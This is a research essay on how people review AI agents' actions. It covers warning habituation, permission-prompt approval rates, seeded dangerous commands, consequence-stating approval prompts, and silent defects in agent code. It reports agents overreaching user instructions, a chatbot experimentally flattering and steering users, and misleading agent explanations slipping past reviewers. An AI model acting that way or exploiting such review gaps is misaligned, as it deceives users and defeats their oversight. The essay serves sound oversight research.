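In 2015 Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow in the brain, to study how people habituate to computer security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The drop was much smaller for a warning that changed its appearance. In a second experiment, which tracked mouse movements, people also habituated less to the changing warning.

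A familiar image may take less effort to process, so less brain activity doesn't prove that people miss anything. A 2018 study by Vance, Anderson and colleagues is more useful because it also measured what people did. Brain imaging and eye tracking showed that attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week, with a partial recovery between days. In the study's three-week field experiment, people saw warnings about privacy permissions as they installed apps on their mobile devices. They heeded the standard warnings less and less. Adherence to warnings that changed their appearance fell much more slowly and was still high at the end.

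The recovery between days could be due to rest, but tiredness and distrust don't easily explain why changing the warnings' appearance helped. Three weeks is short compared with the time a reviewer spends in the job, and people may eventually get used to all the variations.

An oversight interface can't vary everything about its warnings, because reviewers rely on a stable colour code and a predictable place to look. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a warning's colour and position and vary its layout or border. This would need testing, since colour and position may be the features people have stopped noticing.

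### Making people act on the decisive text

In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues designed more forceful dialogue boxes, which drew attention to the most important text by highlighting it or by temporarily blocking the risky choice. In two experiments, people saw what looked like a genuine request to install software, with clues that it might be harmful. Those whose dialogue temporarily blocked the risky choice were less likely to ignore the clues than those who saw an ordinary dialogue.

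In a third experiment, people dismissed the same dialogue many times before crucial information appeared in a field that had never mattered. Those who saw the blocking designs were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw the ordinary one.

This experiment couldn't show how much harm the repetition had done, because everyone had seen the dialogue many times. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore repeated it in 2014 with groups that had seen the dialogue less often. With the ordinary dialogue, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third after more repetition. Designs that delayed people did better. Repetition still weakened some of them, but not the two designs that made people act on the text itself, for example by typing it out.

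These designs take time on every request, including the harmless ones. Suppose that typing the name of a destination server takes five seconds and that one request in a thousand is dangerous. People would spend about 83 minutes typing for each dangerous request. That is a small amount of time to spend on stopping a password leak, if typing the name makes them notice that the server is wrong. But someone who must do this a hundred times a day may look for a way to turn the requests off, so it seems best to reserve the design for a few irreversible actions.

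### What a 93 per cent approval rate means

Many AI agents pause to ask permission before they act. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 had some form of approval while the agent runs. One of the best known is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the agent's default settings required approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

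Discussions of approval fatigue often cite the figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. It comes from a single sentence in Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which doesn't say how many users or prompts the figure covers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97 per cent and suggested that many users were approving prompts reflexively.

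A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because careful people also approve harmless requests. Let p be the share of requests that deserve refusal, H the share of those that the user refuses, and F the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. The approval rate is then

A = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)

The table assumes that one request in a thousand deserves refusal.

| User | Harmful requests refused (H) | Harmless requests refused (F) | Approval rate |
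|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Catches every harmful request | 100% | 2.9% | 97.0% |
| Catches no harmful request | 0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |

The last two users have the same approval rate, although one is a perfect safeguard and the other is useless. When harmful requests are this rare, we can infer almost nothing about H from the approval rate.

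Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents to them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users therefore do not approve everything by reflex. But a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, so users would reject more plans even if they read plans and permission requests equally carefully.

The approval rate also leaves out the prompts that people have turned off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. If a user has allowed all the routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, so the user might approve a smaller share of them while being less protected overall.

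To find out whether people are paying attention, an organisation would need separate approval rates for requests that independent judges consider harmful and those they consider harmless. It could also record how long people take to answer and whether they open the details, since a user who approves a long script in half a second can't have read it. Real harmful requests are rare, so the quickest way to estimate how often people approve them is to insert harmful test requests.

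### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real command. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

About 17 per cent of testers refused the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with habituation, but tiredness could also have caused it. If Anthropic didn't randomise when the command appeared, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Repetition within the session also can't explain why about 83 per cent of testers approved the command early on. Some may already have been in the habit of approving such prompts, and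 others may not have understood the command or cared what happened in an environment that wasn't theirs.

The same article describes auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks actions in place of a person. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

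The comparison supports a product change that Anthropic was announcing, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the test can't show whether they failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to refuse. The engineering article gives a worse figure for an earlier version of the classifier, which missed 17 per cent of 52 unauthorised actions from real sessions. Anthropic says there that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

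### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more attentive than Anthropic's testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7 per cent believed they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

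The answers also suggest that people ration their attention. About 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent at unexpected ones. This would be a sensible way to handle a long series of mostly harmless prompts, but it only works if people can tell at a glance which requests are risky, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

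However, people are poor judges of their own attention, and someone who approves a request without reading it doesn't see what they missed. Salerno and colleagues therefore suspect that they underestimated the share of respondents who had become less careful. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and online groups about AI agents, so they may differ from other users.

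### When people stop being asked

Human review can fail because the user is never prompted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that misused access to files or could have done so. Inadequate user review was a cause in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. Six involved both.

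A more noticeable prompt could not have helped a user who had switched prompts off, and it might have annoyed that user into switching them off sooner. Zhong and colleagues argue that people choose automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

The reports can't show how often approval works, because people seldom report a prompt that led them to refuse a bad command. Only 158 of the reports described incidents with confirmed harm, while the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses.

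Letting people settle some decisions in advance seems like a good way to reduce repeated prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this approach with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

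The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of excessive actions that people blocked was about 20 percentage points lower with the rules. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked.

If the number of prompts were the main problem, people with fewer prompts should have blocked more. But the groups also differed in other ways, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause much habituation. Some people may also have noticed that a request went beyond the task and approved it because they liked the idea, which wouldn't be a failure of attention.

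### A prominent prompt that hides the effect

Even an attentive person can't judge a request that leaves out the decisive information. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt shows a shell script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches the file for both words. The script just changes one word, but a user has to understand shell commands to see that. One of the possible answers also lets the agent use the same editing command in future without asking.

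A short command can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file contains, even though it looks like routine installation. A harmless-looking command to build a program can also run code from a component that an attacker has altered, and that code might read the user's login keys.

Methods that hold attention can help only if the prompt contains something worth reading. In the folder example, the agent might ask to run a script called "sync.sh" that sends a file of passwords to an outside server. A large red box around the name would make the reviewer look at it but wouldn't reveal what the script does. Varying the box's appearance wouldn't either, and having the reviewer type "sync.sh" would only focus their attention on the wrong text.

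### Prompts that state the consequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of better content in approval requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv" and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

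Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four designs:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action
- a prompt that also gave the exact details, such as the file and recipient
- a prompt that added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps in order of time
- a prompt with the same facts as the log, organised around a statement of what the action would do

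For the invoices, the last design displayed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The statement did not cover whether this was allowed. Volunteers could open the steps that supported the statement. The last column gives an approximate d′, calculated from pooled approval rates, counting refusals of unsafe requests as hits.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Sensitivity (d′) |
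|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.4 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

People who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests. They also refused slightly more safe ones, so part of the improvement came from being more willing to refuse. The rise in d′ suggests that they were also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

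The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain than the benefit of adding information. Compared with the full log, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design. One sentence may not be enough to explain a long chain of causes.

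Prompts that stated the consequence took twice as long as conventional ones, which adds up to about 14 extra minutes over 50 requests. The extra time might be acceptable for a few important actions, but it is another reason to avoid asking for approval of trivial ones.

Each person in this experiment saw only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, so the experiment tested whether people could understand a request when they were looking for problems. They might read the same statement far less carefully after approving hundreds of harmless requests. The statements in the experiment were also correct, whereas in a separate test the software behind the design detected only 89 per cent of 120 violations. A reviewer who trusted its summary could easily miss the rest.

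### Showing changes before they become permanent

It is often impossible to tell what a command will do before it runs. Zhong and colleagues address this problem with YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent work as usual while leaving the original files unchanged. The user then sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and can keep or discard the changes.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS blocks access to protected places and asks the user about the file itself, such as a login key. In the folder example, the reviewer would see a request to read the password file. This is much easier to judge than a request to run "sync.sh", although the reviewer would still need to know why the agent wants the file.

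In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still provisional, so a user could have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted users less without reducing the success rate. These results don't show how often a person would spot one bad change in a long list.

### Whose words come first

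When an agent requests approval to run a command, it often also writes the accompanying explanation. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the explanation may repeat the misunderstanding. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a guide to the software that connects a language model to its tools, recommends showing the system's own warning first, in a separate labelled row, followed by the agent's description. It also suggests allowing single-tap approval only for requests without a warning, and letting people refuse requests from a locked phone but not approve them.

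This takes up an extra row and makes approval by phone slower. The advice is plausible, but it comes mainly from one developer's experience with his own program and with other tools. His tests checked that the software displayed the warning first, not whether people make better decisions when it does.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested approval requests with 15 language models as reviewers and no human participants. The paper's system builds each request from the action that will actually run and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The models refused 30 per cent of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98 per cent when they saw the system's version. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests in the system's version, mostly because the test materials contained placeholder text.

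Language models read every word they receive, but people faced with repeated prompts often don't. The study's other reviewers were simple programs that approved requests by fixed rules. One compared the displayed action with the task, and for this reviewer the system's version reduced the success rate of misleading requests from 54 to 3 per cent. Another accepted the agent's explanation whenever it appeared, and the success rate stayed at 54 per cent until Kodathala and colleagues removed the explanation. These results follow largely from the programs' rules, so they show what would happen if people behaved in these ways, but not how many people do.

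Kodathala and colleagues modelled fatigue by assuming that each prompt makes a reviewer more likely to approve the next request, then compared several policies for when to ask for approval. Under their central assumption about the rate of fatigue, misleading requests succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 31 per cent when it asked only about amounts of money and new payees. The ranking of the policies changed when they assumed a different rate. Choosing between the policies would require measuring how quickly real people stop reading when harmful requests are as rare as they are in ordinary work.

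## Complex anomalies that must be understood as well as noticed

Some anomalous steps don't look unusual because they are wrong only in context. In the invoice example, the request to send "report.csv" was wrong only because of what the agent had put in the file several steps earlier.

Work can also be wrong only because it doesn't match what the user asked for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) used a programming task in which a coding agent had to merge overlapping class times in the same room. The agent's only error was writing "<=" instead of "<", so its code also merged back-to-back classes, which should have stayed separate. The same line would be correct in a program that works out when a room is occupied.

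A reviewer notices an anomaly on becoming aware that something may be wrong, and diagnoses it by working out what is wrong and why. A badge beside the line with "<=" could make a reviewer notice it, but to diagnose the problem the reviewer would still have to know how the program should treat back-to-back classes.

A flag can save a lot of work even when the anomaly lies in the relation between steps. A trace of 60 steps contains 1,770 pairs of steps (60 × 59 / 2). If the detector marks one step of the pair that matters, only 59 pairs are left to consider. If the anomaly depends on three steps, marking one of them reduces the possible combinations from 34,220 to 1,711. Reviewers don't check combinations one at a time, so these counts are only a rough indication of how much work can remain after a reviewer has found one piece of a complex anomaly.

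### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks participants had to run before handing over the work. In the remaining two, it had a visible failure, so the checks failed and a comment named the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent. According to their instructions, the checks covered only basic functions.

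Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39 per cent. The share ranged from one in twelve for the class times to nine in twelve for a billing program, so the average over six tasks is a weak basis for estimating how many silent defects people would find in other work.

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but don't give the share that participants fixed. We can't conclude from this comparison that a flag would have helped participants catch the silent failures too. Participants couldn't hand over their work until the checks passed, so they could hardly ignore a visible failure. The comment also gave them part of the diagnosis, and the visible failures were cruder, such as a function that returned nothing at all. The experiment didn't vary the colour, size or placement of the failure message, so it provides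 no evidence about what a flag should look like.

### Where the reviews broke down

In the billing task, the silent defect was that the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from each member's total charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and neither might testing a cancelled charge, though cancellations were part of the task. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero. The reviewer had to think of that test or spot the mistake in the code, then understand the result and correct the program.

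Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases.

| Stage reached | Cases | What stopped the others |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the automatic checks alone |
| Did some further checking | 65 | 23 made only general checks |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 checked a different risk |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 did not recognise what it meant |
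| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | – |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, bringing the total fixed to 28. Of the 43 failures, 29 happened because participants made no further check or only a general one, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, the decisive evidence was on the screen. Better placement or a brighter colour might have helped there, but only if the participant also knew what the result should have been.

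A reminder to check the task's particular risks might have raised the number of defects fixed from 28 to roughly 47 of the 71, which would still leave a third unfixed. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 cases (65 per cent) in which they checked such a risk. The estimate assumes that a reminder would have led to a relevant check in all 29 cases that lacked one, and that people would then have succeeded at the same rate. This is probably optimistic, because people who think of a relevant check unprompted are likely to be better at interpreting it.

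Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on how many they fixed. People who delegate work to agents every day may therefore be no better at checking it than people who rarely do.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

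Participants rated their confidence after each task on a scale from 1 to 5. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to fix a silent defect, they gave a 4 or 5. A supervisor who re-examined only work rated 3 or lower would have looked at only nine of those failures.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on average, in the task where they succeeded. People who generally gave high ratings were not reliably more thorough than those who gave low ratings. Finding a defect may also make people feel more thorough, so a low rating isn't necessarily a warning they could have acted on beforehand.

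Time on the task differed more clearly. People spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't, though some of the extra time went into the repair. Eye tracking did not reliably distinguish a person's successful attempts from their failed ones. This makes sense if the code was hard to interpret, since a person who misunderstands a line may look at it for as long as one who understands it.

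### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Overall, Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that a visible failure made people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully. In rounds of three tasks, participants fixed 39 per cent of silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40 per cent of those that came after it.

However, task order seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. One success by the agent may have been enough to restore their trust in it. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each task.

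The result is fragile because only six people had the correct task in between, and they may have been weaker at finding defects. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the two groups together fixed 13 of 35 defects, but 40 per cent of 35 is 14. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, its share doubles from 1 of 11 to 2 of 11. It would be unwise to plan reminders around a decline based on so few cases.

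Feedback about silent defects may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants learnt how their solutions had actually performed. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback, and they fixed 18 of 35 after it. They seem to have checked more effectively, since they recognised the defect in 54 per cent of cases, up from 31, while the share of cases with some extra checking stayed at about 92 per cent.

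Practice could explain part of this improvement. Some of it may be specific to the experiment, as one participant said the results made them suspect a trap in the questions. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so suspicion was justified. A reviewer whose agent is nearly always right would have less reason to stay suspicious.

### Warnings about manipulative replies

A chatbot can manipulate people in replies that look like ordinary help. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about such replies on 150 people, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten set points, the chatbot flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human experiences, introduced a topic the user hadn't raised or encouraged something harmful. An unrequested topic, for example, doesn't look unusual, so only someone who remembers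 the request can tell that it doesn't belong.

A separate AI classifier checked every exchange. For two of the five groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the classifier detected manipulation. These participants then saw a message with the suspected type of manipulation and a prompt to reconsider. Participants in every group could click an icon to report any reply they considered manipulative.

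| Help received (30 people per group) | Manipulative replies reported | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| A briefing and a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The warnings did not lead people to report more manipulation. The median reporting rate was 0 per cent in every group, and 80 per cent of participants reported none of the manipulative replies. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked afterwards how much manipulation had been present, the groups' answers also did not differ reliably. But with 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed small or moderate effects.

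The dismissible warnings did change what people chose. Participants who received them followed 18 percentage points fewer of the steered suggestions than those who had no help, and this was the only reliable difference from that group. The clearest example was a choice between two hotels, in which the chatbot praised the one with the lower rating and the higher price. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those who received the warnings.

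People who have just read a warning about a reply have little reason to report it again, which may help explain why they resisted manipulation without reporting it. Reporting also interrupted their trip planning, so the low reporting rates may be due as much to people not bothering as to their not noticing.

Participants may also have changed their choices because the warnings made them more cautious in general. In the group with dismissible warnings, the classifier gave an alert on about nine of the ten manipulative replies and about four of the eighteen others, so roughly one alert in three was false according to the experiment's script. Participants made some choices after ordinary replies too, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only when the chatbot was trying to steer them. If participants also turned down more of its harmless suggestions, they had become more cautious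 (a shift in criterion) without getting better at telling manipulative replies from ordinary ones (sensitivity).

Not every steered suggestion was bad. A restaurant the chatbot recommends straight after a compliment can still be worth visiting. The hotel suggestion is more convincing evidence because participants could look up the ratings and prices and see that the other hotel was better.

Making people write an answer had no detectable benefit over letting them dismiss the warning. But in the installation dialogues that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested, typing out the decisive text kept people responsive to it. One possible reason for the difference is that the dog's message accepted any answer, so people could type "ok" and carry on. Copying the decisive text requires them to at least read it.

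### Warnings that come with reasons

A flag can supply part of the diagnosis. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that monitors an AI agent as it analyses data. The tool attaches a warning to the suspicious step, explains the reason on request, links to the relevant file and suggests fixes. In their example, an agent preparing a sales forecast deletes every row with a missing value, which could remove useful early records for each product. A sales manager who can't follow the code could still choose the option to keep those rows.

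Chen and colleagues compared three interfaces, with five participants using each. Participants had 30 minutes for each of two tasks. One interface showed the agent's raw logs. Another, based on an earlier system called DiLLS, added summaries and warnings from the same detection method as MUSE, but participants had to find the context and arrange the repair themselves.

| Result | Raw logs | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
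|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Warnings fixed per person | – | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Average confidence in the results | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

People fixed over three times as many warnings with MUSE as with the other warning interface, although they received slightly fewer with MUSE (36 compared with 39). This is good evidence that people act on a warning more often when they have the tools to deal with it at hand. We can't tell how much the explanations contributed, because MUSE also offered ready-made repairs, scripts to verify results and a way to drag a step into the chat.

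It is less clear that MUSE helped people find errors. Chen and colleagues counted the warnings that people fixed, but they planted no errors and didn't measure how many warnings were correct. Task success was the same with both warning interfaces, but people using the other interface already succeeded nine times out of ten, which left little room for improvement with MUSE.

Confidence differed between groups far more than success did. People using MUSE were much more confident than people using the other warning interface, though both groups did equally well. People with raw logs failed half their tasks but were still more confident than those with summaries and warnings. Warnings that people can't resolve may leave them uneasy about sound work, and the raw logs contained no warnings. With five people per group, this explanation is only a guess.

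Participants asked for revisions seven times after warnings about method, for example that the agent had tested its model on only one split of the data. Warnings about what the data meant had an equally visible badge but led to two revisions and one question. Yet unverified assumptions about the structure of the data accounted for 56 per cent of all warnings. Chen and colleagues conclude that people tended to act when the fix was obvious and to leave warnings unaddressed when they required knowledge of the subject.

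### Alerts for doctors who use an AI aid

Doctors can also notice an alert and misunderstand it. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed four radiologists and four other doctors mock-ups of an AI aid for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays. Coloured boxes marked cases where the AI's confidence was unusually high or low, where the X-ray was unlike those the AI had learnt from (a child's, for example), or where the heat map highlighted an area outside the lungs. A heat map shows which parts of the image influenced the AI's answer, so one that highlights the neck is a reason to distrust that answer.

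One doctor found the wording of the heat-map alert confusing because it seemed to announce an exceptional case in which the AI had reached a brilliant conclusion. Another trusted the AI more after the alert, because the system had at least flagged that its heat map was probably in the wrong place. The alert was meant to warn that this particular answer was less reliable, although trusting the system as a whole more isn't unreasonable. Several doctors dismissed odd heat maps without any alert, because they knew that pneumonia doesn't occur in the neck.

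Radensky and colleagues then tested whether alerts for high and low confidence improved accuracy. Thirty-three radiologists each judged 18 X-rays with the aid, nine with these alerts and nine without. They rated how suspicious each image was, saw the AI's suggestion and rated the image again. The alerts had no detectable effect on how far the second rating moved towards the correct answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. The radiologists didn't reliably prefer the version with alerts either.

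The alert had little room to improve the radiologists' accuracy. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, they had already correctly judged an average of seven of the eight images for which the AI's confidence was unusually high or low. Both versions also displayed that confidence as a percentage, so the alert mostly repeated what the radiologists could already read. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit in harder cases, and it didn't test the alerts for unusual images or heat maps.

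A more basic limit of these alerts is that they give reviewers no information about the case itself. A radiologist who learns that the AI is only 51 per cent sure knows to give its answer little weight, but learns nothing more about the patient's lungs. One doctor said that the low-confidence alert made them rely on their own skills, which is sensible only if the doctor has those skills.

### Whether explanations improve detection or only trust

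Explanations have raised people's confidence more consistently than their accuracy. The redesigned interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people faster but barely more accurate, and MUSE raised confidence but did not measurably improve success compared with the other warning interface. The approval prompts that stated an action's consequence were more promising, although their advantage over a full log of the same facts was uncertain.

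What an explanation describes may matter more than how much detail it gives. In another study with twelve people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of an agent's finished work. People found the most errors with a summary built around the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out one step wrongly, so a description of the plan may reassure people without showing them the error. But people felt lost when a summary left out the process altogether.

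A clearer display can help people find facts without helping them judge what those facts mean. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. They answered faster with a new interface than with the comparison interface, and were right 93 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent. Reviewers need such facts, but in the billing task people could see the program's output and still fail to realise that a refund should have reduced it.

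Explanations seem most useful when they make an answer easier to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task oneself. By that standard, "possible billing error, 0.83" is a poor flag, because the reviewer must still work out what to test. "A charge of 40 and a refund of 40 give a total of 40" is much better, because the reviewer can run that example in seconds and see that the total should be zero, even if they distrust the detector.

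A flag could also pose the problem as a question, such as "What should the total be after a full refund?" Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of statements better when an AI framed its assessment as a question than when it explained the answer. A question makes the reviewer do some of the reasoning, which helps if the detector is wrong. But a reviewer who doesn't know the answer gets less help than an explanation would give.

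All these flags depend on the detector finding something. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface could instead show which requirements the existing checks leave untested. The software can display "No test covers refunds" without recognising a defect, because the statement is true whether or not the program handles refunds correctly. The message would also point people towards a relevant check, and 29 of the 43 failures lacked one. Nobody has yet tested the idea in this setting, and reviewers might ignore a long list of untested requirements too.

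The idea also depends on somebody having stated the requirements. If the agent's instructions for the class times had not made clear that back-to-back classes stay separate, there would have been no requirement to test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct answer often changed while the agent was working. The reviewer then has to decide what the agent should have done before anyone can say whether it went wrong.

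## How detection is measured and how far the findings transfer

Seeded cases are known anomalies planted among real or test cases. The share that reviewers find is an estimate of their hit rate, but it is useful only if the planted anomalies are about as hard to find as real ones and reviewers don't recognise them as tests.

### What to seed

Past incidents are the natural source of anomalies to plant in tests. In the folder example, an organisation could take ordinary traces of agents tidying folders and add a step that copies fake passwords to an outside server. It should give the unaltered traces to other reviewers, so that it can count false alarms on otherwise identical runs. It should also pass the altered traces through the real detector, which will flag some and miss others much as it does in ordinary work.

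Some seeded errors should be steps that the agent left out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People may have different weaknesses, but a test with only inserted errors could not show whether they also miss omissions.

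The mix of easy and hard planted errors also affects the result. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded planted errors by severity. The strongest AI reviewers found 57 to 73 per cent of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. An organisation that changes the mix between tests could therefore mistake an easier test for better reviewing.

Even experts may disagree about whether a complex fault counts as an anomaly. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training judged whether 40 statistical analyses contained major errors. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before a complex planted fault is used in a study, several people should therefore independently agree that it is wrong. Researchers should also check apparent false alarms, because a reviewer may have found a real anomaly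 that nobody planted.

### What to record

A single score for "caught" would hide where reviewers fail. For the leaked passwords, an organisation could record five things separately.

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The reviewer opens step 41 or reports a suspicion about it |
| Diagnosis | The reviewer explains that the agent sent passwords outside without permission |
| Action | The reviewer stops the run and has the passwords changed |
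| Delay | The time from the leak to each of these events |
| False alarms | The share of normal runs that the reviewer reports or stops |

If a brighter badge increases noticing but not diagnosis, making it even brighter is unlikely to help. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a suitable way to record diagnosis. Machine-learning researchers looked for 36 planted errors in a paper written by an AI agent, and for each finding they recorded its location, a short summary and an explanation.

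Average detection delays can be misleading because they leave out anomalies that nobody finds. A design that helps reviewers find only the easiest half of the anomalies may look faster than one that helps them find nearly all. The share of anomalies that reviewers stop within a fixed time, such as five minutes, is a better measure for comparing designs.

False alarms are necessary for calculating sensitivity (d′), but d′ can also mislead. It assumes that the evidence varies equally among normal cases and anomalies. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* found that this assumption fails in baggage screening and recommends also reporting

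d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence in normal cases divided by its spread in cases with a target, and the recommended value for baggage screening is 0.5. Suppose s is 0.5 for a reviewer with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent, which gives a d′ of 2. If the reviewer only becomes stricter about what counts as a target, the rates could fall to 69 and 2.3 per cent. d′ then rises to 2.5, although the reviewer is no better at telling targets from normal cases, while d_a stays at about 1.9. The value of s for agent traces is unknown, so researchers would have to estimate it, for example by asking reviewers how confident they are in each answer.

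### How to keep the test hidden

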